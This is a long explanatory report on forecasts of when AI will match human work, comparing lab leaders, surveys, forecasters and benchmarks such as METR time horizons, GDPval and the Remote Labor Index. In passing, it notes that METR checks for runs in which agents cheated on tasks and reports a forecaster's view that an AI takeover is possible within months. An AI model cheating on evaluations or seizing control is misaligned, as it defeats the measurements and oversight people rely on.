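Yann LeCun was the best-known sceptic inside a frontier lab. In early 2025, when he was Meta's chief AI scientist, he said that scaling up large language models, the kind behind ChatGPT and Claude, would never by itself produce human-level AI (Fortune, 2025). He has since left Meta. Because he was objecting to a method, even very fast progress wouldn't prove him wrong if it came from something other than scale. Labs already combine scaling with other methods, such as training models on problems whose answers a computer can check, so both LeCun and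 those who disagree with him can cite the advances since then as support.

Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI who left to start Safe Superintelligence, also expects a longer wait than Amodei does. In November 2025 he told Dwarkesh Patel that a system able to learn as well as a person, and to become superhuman as a result, was perhaps 5 to 20 years away, which means between 2030 and 2045. Eight months later he signed "Pacing the Frontier", according to Willison (2026). Amodei signed it too, although their forecasts did not overlap unless Sutskever had changed his mind by then.

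Insiders' doubts can also fade quickly. Wiblin recounts that Andrej Karpathy, a founding member of OpenAI, said in October 2025 that useful agents were a decade away, then marvelled at them two months later. But his reversal was about coding, and someone can be astonished by a coding agent and still think AI is many years from doing the rest of human work.

### Why the insiders we hear from may mislead

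People who expect AI to transform the world within a few years have a stronger reason to work at a frontier lab than people who think this is nonsense. Suppose, with invented figures, that 200 of 1,000 AI researchers hold the short-timeline view. If 10% of these believers join a lab but only 2% of the doubters do, the lab hires 20 believers and 16 doubters. The view is then held by 56% of the lab's hires, compared with 20% of all the researchers, without anyone having learned anything new. If half the doubters then leave, the lab's share rises to 71%. A commenter on the *Survey of AI safety leaders on x-risk, AGI timelines* raised the same problem with that survey, since people who think AGI is far off are less likely to become AI safety leaders.

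Employees who doubt the forecasts but stay at the labs may also keep quiet. Of the first 1,134 signatories, 267 withheld their names, even though several of their bosses had signed publicly. An employee who thinks the chief executive's forecast is wrong has more reason to be cautious than those signatories did, and may own shares whose value depends on investors believing the forecast.

Colleagues see the same internal results and hear the same arguments, so a thousand of them don't provide a thousand independent opinions. If the errors of *n* forecasters have an average correlation of ρ, their average forecast is only about as accurate as that of *n* / (1 + (*n* − 1)ρ) equally good independent forecasters. For 1,350 people and an invented correlation of 0.3, that is about three independent forecasters.

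Besides selection, insiders may have shorter timelines because they use models months before the public does. The anonymous Anthropic employee complained that many politicians still suspect the capabilities are marketing. Early access helps insiders judge the next model, but it helps less with predicting when AI will be able to do nearly all jobs, because that depends on models nobody has trained yet.

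### What share of insiders hold the view?

Very few employees, even at Anthropic, seem to have shared the strictest forecast, which was powerful AI by early 2027. No published figure shows how many expect it by January 2028. Clark, Legg, Pachocki and Tontchev have all made statements about timing, and none of them has said that the kind of AI Amodei describes is more likely than not by then. The belief that AI will largely take over AI research between about 2028 and 2030 seems much more common, and may well be the majority view among the labs' senior researchers. It is not known whether most of the labs' other employees share it.

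## What do forecasters and researchers outside the labs expect?

Outside the labs, forecasts for AI that can do nearly all human work range from 2027 to the 2050s and later. The late dates come from surveys of large groups, and the early ones from a handful of people who study AI progress closely. Some of these people became about as bullish as Amodei in November 2026. Most of the dates are medians, meaning the forecaster thinks such AI is as likely as not to exist by then.

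### Surveys of AI researchers

The research group AI Impacts has asked AI researchers much the same questions since 2016. The first survey went to researchers who had published at one of two leading machine-learning conferences, and 352 of them (21%) replied, according to *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (2017). AI Impacts' *2023 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2023) reports that the sample had grown to 2,778 by October 2023.

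The main question is about "high-level machine intelligence", defined as the point when "unaided machines can accomplish every task better and more cheaply than human workers". This is close to the widest of the four claims, because it makes no general exception for physical work. In the 2023 survey, the combined forecast was a 10% chance by 2027 and a 50% chance by 2047, according to *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2024). In the survey a year earlier, before ChatGPT came out, the dates were 2029 and 2060.

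AI Impacts also asked when machines would be able to do every *occupation* better and more cheaply than people. Respondents gave this a 50% chance of happening by 2116, according to VentureBeat's *Survey says there's a 50% chance AI beats humans at all tasks*. That is 69 years later than the date for tasks, even though an occupation is a bundle of tasks, so machines that beat people at every task should be able to do every occupation too. In 2022 the gap was 104 years (2164 for occupations and 2060 for tasks).

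So changing the wording moved the answer much further than the arrival of ChatGPT did. The drop from 2060 to 2047 is decent evidence that researchers came to expect faster progress, but neither year deserves much trust. The dates also depend on the analysis. Each researcher gave only three pairs of years and probabilities, and Adamczewski (2024) points out in *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?* that analysts must use judgement to fit a curve to each person's answers and to combine the curves.

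The newest survey wave, from December 2024, covers more than 1,000 researchers, according to Todd (2026) in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*. Their median forecast was that AI would solve a major open mathematics problem, such as one of the Millennium Prize problems, in about 2054. OpenAI solved one of these, the Navier–Stokes problem, in September 2026, about 28 years earlier.

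### The Forecasting Research Institute's panel

The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel defines AGI more exactly. The Forecasting Research Institute, which runs it, surveyed AI experts and superforecasters (people with excellent records of predicting world events) between 20 April and 11 May 2026. To qualify, a commercially available system must outperform a 90th-percentile professional on at least 90% of the useful non-physical tasks in every mainly non-physical occupation, for no more than five times the cost of human labour. This is roughly the claim about all computer work, but it requires less skill than Amodei's standard of Nobel Prize winners.

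In the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026), the median expert gave an 80% chance that most of the panel would agree before 2100 that such a system existed. If that happened, the median date was 2050, with a 25% chance by 2039 and a 75% chance by 2065. Superforecasters also gave an 80% chance, with a median date of 2047.

People who quote the 2050 figure can easily miss the "if". Multiplying by 0.8 gives the experts roughly a 20% chance by 2039, 40% by 2050 and 60% by 2065, so their true even-odds date is some years after 2050. (This is approximate, since it combines medians from separate questions.)

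The panel has underestimated the pace of AI progress in its nearer-term forecasts. In the same survey, the median expert expected that by the end of 2026 the best model would complete, with 80% success, software tasks that take a skilled person 3.4 hours. On 8 May, before the survey had closed, METR reported 3 hours and 6 minutes for an Anthropic model. In 2025 the experts had also given a 60% chance that AI would solve, or substantially help to solve, a Millennium Prize problem by 2040. But both forecasts were about problems with checkable answers, so experts who misjudged them may still be right that AI will take decades to match a good manager or lawyer.

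An average forecast also hides a lot of disagreement. In *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel*, about half of the variation in forecasts came from differences between experts and half from each expert's own uncertainty.

People also often quote the forecasting site Metaculus, but its best-known AGI question is a poor match for the labs' claims. Unlike the definition of powerful AI, the question requires general robotic abilities and doesn't require the ability to complete long projects or do original science.

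### Why forecasts lengthened in 2025

Forecast timelines got longer in 2025 even though AI progress sped up, because many people had expected it to speed up more. Greenblatt (2025), in *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)*, wrote in August that he had seen fairly good arguments for very fast progress that year, which might have meant models completing eight-hour software tasks with a 50% success rate by then. Instead, the length of task they could manage doubled about every 135 days, compared with every 185 days in 2024, with no very large jump.

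Wiblin recalls that AI agents were too unreliable for most people to use that autumn, and that the public saw GPT-5 as a flop although it was exactly on trend.

The AI Futures Project, a small forecasting group led by former OpenAI researcher Daniel Kokotajlo, also moved its dates back. Its April 2025 scenario, *AI 2027*, described AI taking over AI research in 2027. Even then, Kokotajlo's own median for an intelligence explosion was 2028, and his co-authors' medians were in the later 2020s or early 2030s, according to Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027*. The group's *AI Futures Model* (2025), published that December, put the full automation of coding three to five years later than its previous model had. Much of the change came from a lower estimate of how far AI would speed up research before it could do all the coding, which was more a correction to the model than a response to disappointing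 AI progress.

### Why they shortened again in 2026

The mood changed within weeks of the release of Claude Opus 4.5 in late 2025. Wiblin attributes this to models becoming reliable enough at each step that handing over a whole well-specified task was finally quicker than doing it yourself. Small gains in reliability can have this effect. Raising an agent's success rate on each step from 99% to 99.9% raises its chance of finishing a 100-step task without a mistake from 37% to 90%.

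Over the next few months, several forecasters moved their dates forward:

- **Paul Christiano**, an AI researcher then working for the US government, wrote in March 2026 that "1–4 year timelines are consistent with existing trends". He was writing in a personal capacity and gave no probability. His point was that there were no longer strong quantitative signs that transformative AI was *not* coming soon, which is weaker than saying that it was.
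- **Kokotajlo and Eli Lifland** of the AI Futures Project revised their medians for an Automated Coder, the point at which a leading lab would sooner lose its human software engineers than stop using AI for coding. Kokotajlo's moved from late 2029 to mid-2028 and Lifland's from early 2032 to mid-2030, according to the AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026). Their medians for AI at least as good as top experts at virtually all cognitive tasks, which they call Top-Expert-Dominating AI or TED-AI, moved about a year and a half closer.
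- **Greenblatt** nearly doubled his probability of fully automated AI research by the end of 2028, from about 15% to just under 30%, in Redwood Research's *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks* (2026).

Kokotajlo and Lifland had two main reasons. Both now thought the length of coding task that AI can complete was doubling about every four months rather than every five and a half. Kokotajlo was also so impressed by Claude Opus 4.6 that he cut his estimate of the task length an Automated Coder would need to handle from three years of human work to one. At a doubling every four months, that change alone shortens his forecast by about six months.

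Greenblatt had seen AI complete software projects that would take people months or years, as long as the AI could easily check its own work. He kept his figure below 30% because the models still had poor judgement, which was improving much more slowly. He gave perhaps a 26% chance of full automation, meaning that firing every human researcher would slow progress by only about 5%. He also warned that his guesses weren't very stable.

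His later dates still span a wide range. His median for AI contributing more to AI research than all the human researchers was early 2031, and his median for TED-AI was roughly mid-2034, about three and a half years later. But he expected the wait between the two to be only about 1.75 years. These figures can be consistent because medians don't add up when each stage has some chance of taking very long. Suppose, with invented figures, that two stages each have a 60% chance of taking one year and a 40% chance of taking ten. The median for each stage is one year, but the chance that both are quick is only 36%, and the median for the two together is 11 years.

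Greenblatt compared his dates with those of another forecaster, Ajeya Cotra. Her median was early 2030 for a similar milestone in AI research and mid-2032 for one that includes the physical work of making and running AI, such as mining and manufacturing. Greenblatt's version of the second milestone is slightly broader because it also covers winning wars, and his median for it was late 2034.

Wiblin's own timelines shortened by about a year between January and July. In January, he would have been "pretty shocked" by fully automated AI research in 2027, but thought it imaginable in 2028 and plausible by 2029 or 2030. By July, he thought it imaginable in 2027 and plausible in 2028, though he still saw "a very real chance" that it would not arrive until the mid-2030s. The philosopher Toby Ord also argues for wide uncertainty in his essay *Broad timelines*, one of Wiblin's sources. A forecaster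 who takes that uncertainty seriously should state a range and plan for both ends of it, because a plan built around 2028 may fail if AI arrives in 2036, and vice versa.

When Wiblin recorded his review, he was a little surprised that AI hadn't achieved more in mathematics. OpenAI released hundreds of mathematical results afterwards, in October. They may not have changed his view much, because he already assumed that AI would become superhuman at mathematics and was watching to see whether it could run a café or a shop.

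In their August *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) shortened their forecasts only slightly but became more confident in them. Three ways of estimating when the Automated Coder will arrive, based on the length of coding tasks, the speedup AI gives engineers and AI companies' revenue, had produced similar answers. Halstead gave it a 60% chance of arriving by January 2030 and an 80% chance by January 2035. All these figures assume that AI develops as fast as is technically feasible, with no government slowing it down.

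### The revisions of November 2026

Less than three months later, the AI Futures Project moved its dates again, by much more. METR had estimated that Anthropic was making AI progress at about twice its historical rate, and guessed that AI was responsible for perhaps 80% of the acceleration. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, took this to mean that AI was already speeding up AI progress by a factor of 1.7. Even the most aggressive version of their August model had given less than a 4% chance of such a speedup by November.

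All of them now think a Superhuman AI Researcher will probably arrive in 2027, unless someone deliberately slows development. That milestone is roughly the point where a company would rather rely on AI researchers alone than on the best human researchers without AI. In August, Kokotajlo, the most bullish of them, had given it a 50% chance of arriving before 2029. They also put the chance of TED-AI before 2028 at 35 to 65%. Several simple extrapolations gave dates for the Superhuman AI Researcher between July 2027 and mid-2028. The group's main model, adjusted to fit the 1.7 figure, gave a median of February 2027.

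Others moved in the same direction. Mowshowitz (2026) reports in *Quickly, There's No Time* that Christiano now thinks very rapid progress may be close, and an AI takeover possible within 6 to 12 months, and that Dwarkesh Patel expects superintelligence by 2030. Mowshowitz himself puts the chance of a Superhuman AI Researcher in 2027 at somewhat less than 50%, but he would be surprised not to see something close to it by the end of 2028. He worries that some people are overreacting, but also thinks many of them should have changed their minds months earlier, since Anthropic and OpenAI had already been describing their internal pace.

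Many of these revisions respond to the same report about one company, so they are less independent than they look. METR's estimate was also imprecise. METR would not have been surprised by anything from 1.3 to 3 times the historical rate. If the true figure were 1.3, and AI still accounted for 80% of the acceleration, AI would be speeding up progress by a factor of only about 1.2.

Tadepalli (2026), in *I don't expect superintelligence in 2027*, had at first largely endorsed METR's findings but came to doubt the conclusions others drew from them. A company whose researchers become more productive has good reason to give them more computing power for experiments, and METR had not ruled out that this extra computing power explained an important part of the acceleration. Google DeepMind had also caught up with its rivals' public models, although its published results on automating research looked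 less dramatic than Anthropic's. That would be odd if AI-driven research already determined which company was ahead.

His most important objection concerns the step from a Superhuman AI Researcher to TED-AI. People with long timelines often accept that AI may soon automate AI research, but doubt that this would quickly produce AI that can do everything else, because other fields need data that a lab can't easily collect. METR studied the pace of AI research at Anthropic, so its report can't settle that question. The objection weakens the 35 to 65% estimate for TED-AI but has little effect on the forecast of a Superhuman AI Researcher in 2027.

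### Why outsiders disagree

Wiblin traces the disagreement to four unknowns. Nobody knows how many skills AI needs before it can improve itself without people, or whether some crucial ability, such as original insight, is very hard to train with current methods. It is also unclear how much training on checkable problems like coding improves performance on work that is hard to check. And even if a lab replaced all its researchers with AI, its pace of progress might only double, because it would still have too few chips for experiments. Someone optimistic about all four can reasonably expect superintelligence in 2028, while someone pessimistic about them may expect to wait another 15 to 25 years.

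Some of the gap comes from differences in assumptions, definitions and timing. The AI Futures Project assumes no deliberate slowdown, while the expert panel counts a system as AGI only if it is on sale, affordable and recognised as AGI by most of the panel. The panel also answered before the autumn's mathematics results and the METR report.

Selection probably matters here, as it does at the labs, because people who expect AGI soon are more likely to spend their careers forecasting it. The best-known outside forecasters are also not fully independent of the labs. Kokotajlo and Christiano both used to work at OpenAI, and in April the AI Futures Project counted some lab researchers' continued confidence as modest evidence for short timelines. When such forecasters agree with the labs, it is partly because they have already taken the labs' views into account.

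### How far apart are insiders and outsiders?

| Forecaster | When | Milestone | Forecast |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2,778 AI researchers | October 2023 | Machines better and cheaper at every task | 10% by 2027, 50% by 2047 |
| The same survey | October 2023 | Machines better and cheaper at every occupation | 50% by 2116 |
| Panel's experts | April–May 2026 | AGI, as the panel defines it | 50% by 2050, if it comes before 2100 |
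| Panel's superforecasters | April–May 2026 | The same | 50% by 2047, on the same condition |
| Kokotajlo | April 2026 | Automated Coder | 50% by mid-2028 |
| Lifland | April 2026 | Automated Coder | 50% by mid-2030 |
| Greenblatt | April 2026 | Fully automated AI research | About 26% by the end of 2028 |
| Greenblatt | April 2026 | TED-AI | 50% by about mid-2034 |
| Wiblin | July 2026 | Fully automated AI research | "Plausible" in 2028 |
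| Halstead | August 2026 | Automated Coder | 60% by January 2030 |
| AI Futures Project's authors | November 2026 | Superhuman AI Researcher | Likely in 2027 |
| AI Futures Project's authors | November 2026 | TED-AI | 35–65% before 2028 |
| Mowshowitz | November 2026 | Superhuman AI Researcher | Somewhat under 50% in 2027 |
| Patel | November 2026 | Superintelligence | Expects it by 2030 |

Clark's and Greenblatt's forecasts are the fairest to compare because they were made about a month apart and cover similar events by the end of 2028. Clark gave a 60% chance of a model that can train its own successor, and Greenblatt gave a 26% chance of fully automated AI research. Greenblatt's odds are about a quarter of Clark's. They disagreed substantially, but both thought such an event could well happen and neither was close to certain.

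Some outsiders expect something like powerful AI about when lab leaders do, and others expect it years or decades later. The middle of Amodei's latest window is the end of 2027. Greenblatt's April median for TED-AI was about six and a half years after that date, and the panel's conditional median for its own, somewhat easier milestone was more than 22 years after it. The AI Futures Project's forecast is now close to Amodei's, and more bullish than Clark's in May, when he gave a 30% chance for 2027.

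## How fast are AI agents improving on well-specified tasks?

The strongest evidence for the lab leaders' forecasts comes from well-specified tasks, which have clear instructions and a result that someone can check quickly, often automatically. These include repairing a program until it passes a set of tests, but not deciding which program to write. AI agents have improved so fast on well-specified tasks that the benchmarks used to measure them are now too easy for the best agents.

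### How METR measures a time horizon

METR expresses the difficulty of a task as the time a skilled person needs for it. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* describes the procedure, which runs roughly as follows:

1. METR pays professionals, with about five years' experience on average, to do each task as quickly as they can. It takes the geometric mean of the successful times, a kind of average that one very slow tester can't distort much.
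2. An AI agent attempts each task six times, generally with the same instructions and tools as the people had. A program scores the results, and staff check for runs in which the agent cheated.
3. METR fits a curve that gives the agent's chance of success at each task length. The chance falls as tasks get longer.
4. The length at which the curve crosses 50% is the model's 50% time horizon.

The curve gives the odds of success as (*h*/*t*)^β, where *h* is the 50% horizon, *t* is the length of the task, and β sets how steeply the odds fall as tasks get longer. OpenAI's GPT-5 had a 50% horizon of 2 hours 17 minutes and an 80% horizon of 25 minutes, according to tdo (2025), in *tdko's Shortform*. An 80% chance of success is odds of 4 to 1, so β is about 0.8. GPT-5 would then have a 36% chance on a task twice as long as its 50% horizon and a 24% chance on one four times as long. Because the odds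 fall gradually, a model can sometimes finish very long tasks and still fail at some short ones.

The horizon measures how difficult a task is rather than how long the agent takes, which is usually several times less than a person would need. METR also requires that a task can't be split into independent pieces, so a thousand one-hour problems still count as one-hour work. A long debugging job in which each repair exposes a new fault counts at its full length.

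### How quickly the horizon has grown

According to Wiblin's summary, the horizon of the best models doubled about every seven months up to mid-2024 and has doubled about every four months since. The earlier rate multiplies the horizon by 3.3 in a year, and the later rate by eight.

The four-month figure is rounded. METR's *Time Horizon 1.1*, a January 2026 revision, gives a doubling time of 196 days since 2019, 131 days since 2023 and 89 days since 2024. METR's older, smaller set of tasks gave 165 days since 2023 and 109 days since 2024. Changing the tasks also changed individual models' scores. GPT-5's horizon, for example, rose by 55%, to 3 hours 34 minutes.

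| Model | Released | 50% time horizon | 95% range |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 3.5 minutes | 1.6 to 6.9 minutes |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | February 2025 | 1 hour | 32 minutes to 1 hour 46 minutes |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 3 hours 34 minutes | 2 to 8 hours |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | November 2025 | 5 hours 20 minutes | 3 to 12 hours |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | About 12 hours | 5 to 66 hours |

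The figures for Opus 4.6 come from *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026). In January, Ajeya Cotra, who now works at METR, had made a central forecast of a 24-hour horizon for the best model at the end of 2026, with a 20% chance of more than about 40 hours. Within weeks, Opus 4.6 was halfway to 24 hours.

Its range is so wide because METR was running out of hard tasks. Only 31 of the 228 tasks in the January set would take a person eight hours or more, and METR had timed people on just five of those and estimated the times for the rest. In May, when it added an early version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview, METR warned that any measurement above 16 hours was unreliable.

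On 20 November, METR published a new task set with much longer tasks in Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*. Faisal (2026), *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work*, relays a report by The Information that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra can now finish tasks that take a person about a working week, and that this horizon is doubling roughly every 3.6 months. If that is right, the best models have already reached the top of the range Cotra thought likely for the end of the year.

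### From two working days to a month

A full-time employee works about 2,000 hours a year, or 167 hours a month. Getting from a 16-hour horizon to 167 hours takes log₂(167/16), or 3.4, doublings. Counting from May 2026, a model would succeed at half of month-long tasks in July 2027 at the fast rate (about 14 months) or May 2028 at the slow one (about 24 months). Only the earlier date falls within Amodei's Davos window, which ends in January 2028.

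Few employers would accept a worker who fails at half of what they assign. The best 80% horizon METR reported in May was 3 hours 6 minutes, and reaching 16 hours at that success rate would take another 2.4 doublings.

| Starting point | Doublings to 167 hours | At four months each | At seven months each |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16 hours at 50% success, May 2026 | 3.4 | July 2027 | May 2028 |
| 3.1 hours at 80% success, May 2026 | 5.8 | April 2028 | September 2029 |
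| 40 hours at 50% success, November 2026 | 2.1 | July 2027 | January 2028 |

The first and last rows give the same date at the fast rate, so November's week-long tasks roughly match the earlier trend. Extending the May curve to 90% success gives a horizon of just over an hour and adds another 1.4 doublings, or five to six months at the fast rate, but this estimate is less reliable. METR doesn't report horizons at very high success rates such as 99%, because measuring them would require many more very short tasks, and a few broken tasks could distort the result.

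All these dates assume that the pace holds. METR found that an exponential curve fits the record much better than a straight line, and it saw no sign of the growth slowing, but a good fit to past data can't show when the growth will stop.

### How far can the time horizons be trusted?

If METR's horizons are too long by a constant factor, every projected date moves later by the same amount, but the doubling time doesn't change. One reason to think they are too long is that the testers are new to the code in each task, while a company would give the work to someone who knows the code well. Wiblin suggests that such a person might need only a tenth of the time in some cases. A tenfold error equals 3.3 doublings, or about 13 months at the fast rate, which would move the projected date for month-long tasks from July 2027 to August 2028.

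METR also errs in the opposite direction by averaging only the successful human attempts, which makes hard tasks look shorter than they are. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) found that counting the failures raises the models' horizons by 28 to 47%. It also found that differences between testers could shift the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction, but the doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation. It couldn't rule out that METR had used stronger testers for the harder tasks, which could distort the doubling time too.

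Some doublings of the time horizon are harder than others. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) reanalysed 228 tasks and 26 models and found that 2-minute and 30-minute tasks are almost equally difficult for AI. Going from 3 minutes to 30 is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though both are tenfold increases. Some of the rapid growth in 2023 and 2024 probably came from models passing through this range. But models were past it by early 2025, and the horizon still doubled about every 3.7 months between Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Claude Opus 4.5, which came out nine months apart.

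At its 50% time horizon, a model succeeds about half the time overall, but its chance of success varies from task to task. In tests on tasks of 90 minutes to 3 hours, around its horizon at the time, GPT-5 always solved about a third, sometimes solved another third, and never solved the rest. METR uses this split as a rule of thumb. Repeated attempts help only with the middle group. If each attempt at those tasks has an even chance of success, five attempts raise the overall success rate from 50% to about 66%. More attempts cannot raise it above two thirds, so a company would still need its engineers for the remaining tasks.

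The tasks are also nearly all in software engineering, machine learning or cybersecurity, where AI is at its best. When METR applied its method to other fields in 2025, it found similar time horizons in mathematics, but horizons 40 to 100 times shorter on tasks that involve looking at a screen and clicking through it. Much office work consists of such tasks. Horizons on them were also growing exponentially, and at a doubling every four months, a gap of that size amounts to a delay of about two years.

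Agents seem to be further ahead on the easily checked software projects that impressed Greenblatt. In Redwood Research's post, he estimated that public models in March 2026 already had a 50% horizon of between one month and several years on such tasks, when they need no new ideas. That was around 20 times METR's figure, and he had expected it to be four times. The agent can recover from most of its mistakes because it writes its own tests and works until its program passes them. In two projects that he thought would take people 3 to 30 years, AI did what looked like 3 to 12 months of work, though the code was poor. By his estimate, agents could already do month-long tasks of this kind half the time before the starting point of the extrapolation above.

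AI agents' time horizons are much shorter when measured on real work inside the labs. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (2026), Ramez Naam compared METR-style horizons with what OpenAI and Google have disclosed about AI's performance on their own staff's tasks, including the data in OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026). At 80% success, the METR-style horizons were 33 times as long as OpenAI's and 41 times as long as Google's. If the gap stayed at a factor of 33, progress on real work would lag progress on METR's tasks by five doublings, or 20 months at the fast rate. Naam also argues that the gap is widening, in which case the lag would keep growing.

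Naam's multiples may be too high. He inferred the METR horizons from another index rather than measuring them directly, and an 80% standard is hard to meet if some of the staff's tasks were impossible. Greenblatt had put the gap between METR's tasks and typical internal ones at a factor of only two or three, and did not see it growing rapidly. Even so, Naam's comparison is the best reason to doubt that a month on METR's scale means a month of an employee's work.

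### Tests with a wider range

OpenAI designed GDPval to cover more of the economy. Its first version, in September 2025, had 1,320 tasks from 44 occupations, including nursing, law, accounting and film editing. Professionals with an average of 14 years' experience wrote the tasks based on their own work. Each task requires a finished product, such as a legal brief, a spreadsheet or a care plan. Other experts then compared the AI's version with a professional's without knowing which was which.

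The best model in that first round, Claude Opus 4.1, won or tied 47.6% of these comparisons. In March 2026, OpenAI reported 83% for GPT-5.4. A model that exactly matched professionals would score at least 50%, so the best result went from slightly below the professionals' level to well above it within six months.

Expert comparison is slow and expensive, and later testing on GDPval has switched from human graders to AI ones. In the original study, OpenAI's automated grader agreed with human experts 66% of the time, while human experts agreed with each other 71% of the time. Those rates are close, but an AI grader may prefer the way AI writes, so scores from before and after the switch are not strictly comparable. GDPval also gives the model all the files and instructions it needs, whereas an accountant spends a good part of the week finding out what the client wants and which figures are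 missing.

The Epoch Capabilities Index, from the research organisation Epoch AI, covers the widest range of tests, combining results from about 40 benchmarks, or standard tests, into one score for each model. No single test can track progress for long, because old tests become too easy for new models and new tests are too hard for old ones. Wiblin, who trusts this index more than any other single number, reports that progress was roughly steady from 2022 to 2024. He says it has been two to three times faster since September 2024, when the first reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering, appeared. He notes that other ways of analysing the data show a smaller acceleration.

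Anthropic keeps an internal version of the index that includes its unreleased models. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, reports that by this measure Anthropic's progress between October 2025 and October 2026 was about twice as fast as in the year before. This is the main public evidence behind the METR report that changed so many forecasts in November. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, concedes that the released models alone could be read as showing a single jump, at Claude Mythos, with the same pace before and after it. The unreleased models rule out that reading, but few outsiders can examine them.

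A point on the index doesn't correspond to any amount of work, so doubling the pace doesn't mean AI takes over jobs twice as fast. Hong (2026) found in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* that the two models at the top of the public index in late 2026, Claude Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra, both fell short of the standard Epoch sets for its own employees.

### Mathematics, physics and forecasting

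In mathematics, AI has gone beyond matching professionals. On 6 October 2026, OpenAI posted 722 manuscripts by an unreleased model, with solutions or progress on 372 problems. It withdrew three manuscripts the next day because of a sign error, according to Retraction Watch. Mowshowitz reports in *New Math from OpenAI* that OpenAI had given the model about 4,000 problems, mostly with a single prompt each. The model therefore solved or made progress on about 9% of them.

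The 9% is a share of 4,000 research problems, which, unlike exam questions, nobody had already answered. A mathematician who made progress on that many would be without precedent. But the other 91% matter for a claim about "almost everything", and "progress" can mean less than a full solution. About 45% of the manuscripts came with code that lets a computer check the proof, according to the Xena Project, a group that promotes such checking.

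Later that month OpenAI's models proved the local smoothing conjecture, a problem from 1991 about how sharply waves can focus. The result also settles the Kakeya conjecture in every dimension. That conjecture is about how little room is needed to turn a needle, and human mathematicians had proved the three-dimensional case only the year before. OpenAI dates the proof to 18 October and the computer-checked version to the following day.

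In physics, AI has been much more reliable on less ambitious tasks. *TheoPhysEval* (Chandra et al., 2026) tested GPT-6 Astra on 50 unpublished research calculations in theoretical physics, most of which would take a world expert a day or less. The model got the right final answer on 49, at an average cost of under $3. Several of its answers looked wrong until the researchers found mistakes in the human solutions. This 98% success rate is far higher than METR's curves would suggest for software tasks of similar length. However, the problems were all well defined, and a physicist had already decided that they were worth solving.

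Forecasting contests are a less tidy test, because nobody can check an answer until the outcome is known. AI systems took the top two places in the Metaculus Cup in September 2026, AFP reports, and no AI had won it before. In a separate Metaculus comparison, using questions from May to August, ten professional forecasters beat the ten best bots by 0.26 points per question. Ben Wilson's *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* treats that as a statistical tie. In spring 2025 the professionals had led by 20 points. This is the best sign so far that rapid gains extend beyond code and proofs, although each question still has exact wording, a deadline and rules for deciding the answer.

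### Which version of the claim does this support?

The evidence is strongest for the narrowest of the four claims, that AI will do all the coding at a frontier lab. If that means writing the code, the forecast has nearly come true, and by mid-2027 AI could plausibly finish month-long programming tasks more often than not. The evidence is weaker for the strong version of the claim, that AI will do a software engineer's whole job. Even with complete instructions, AI probably won't finish month-long tasks 80% of the time until 2028 or 2029.

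These tests cover only part of AI research and of computer work in general. The new METR set includes a few tasks that call for judgement, and models still trail people on those, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). When METR (2026) evaluated Claude Mythos 5.2 in September, it found a substantial improvement on checkable tasks but thought it unlikely, with some uncertainty, that the model could fully automate AI research and development.

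The results fit a somewhat different claim better than any of the four. AI is on course to match or beat professionals by January 2028 at most computer tasks that come with full instructions and a checkable result, whatever the occupation. The most likely exception is work that depends on seeing and using a screen. Amodei's forecast goes further because it also covers work in which someone first has to find out what the task is.

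## How do agents do on open-ended work and whole jobs?

AI agents do much worse at open-ended work, where the goals are unclear, many actions are possible, and the results appear late or are hard to judge. This is the strongest evidence against the lab leaders' claims, because most jobs contain a lot of such work. But the evidence is changing quickly. On a test built from real freelance projects, the best agent's success rate rose from 2.5% to 41.3% in 13 months.

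### Freelance projects

The Center for AI Safety, a research non-profit, and the data company Scale AI created that test, the Remote Labor Index. It has 240 projects, including floor plans, animated advertisements, product designs and data analyses. Mazeika, Gatti and colleagues (2025, *Remote Labor Index*) bought most of them from experienced freelancers, who supplied the brief, the files and their own finished work. Half the projects had taken the freelancer more than 11.5 hours, and some had taken over 100. The median price was $200.

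An agent gets the same brief and files as a freelancer did. Three people then compare its work with the freelancer's, and the agent succeeds if most of them think a reasonable client would accept its version as at least as good. Humans would probably score somewhat below 100% on this test, because a second freelancer doing the same projects would sometimes do worse than the first.

| Results published | Agent or model | Success rate |
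|---|---|---|
| October 2025 | Manus | 2.5% |
| July 2026 | GPT-5.5 | 6.3% |
| July 2026 | Claude Opus 4.8 | 8.3% |
| July 2026 | Claude Fable 5 | 15.8% |
| November 2026 | Claude Fable 5.1 | 17.9% |
| November 2026 | GPT-6 Astra | 20.8% |
| November 2026 | Claude Opus 5.5 | 21.3% |
| November 2026 | Claude Fable 5.2 | 41.3% |

Many of the failures in 2025 were crude. About 46% of the agents' submissions were poor quality, 36% were incomplete and 18% contained corrupted files, with some overlap. Agents delivered videos that lasted seconds instead of minutes, and pictures of a house that were inconsistent from one angle to the next.

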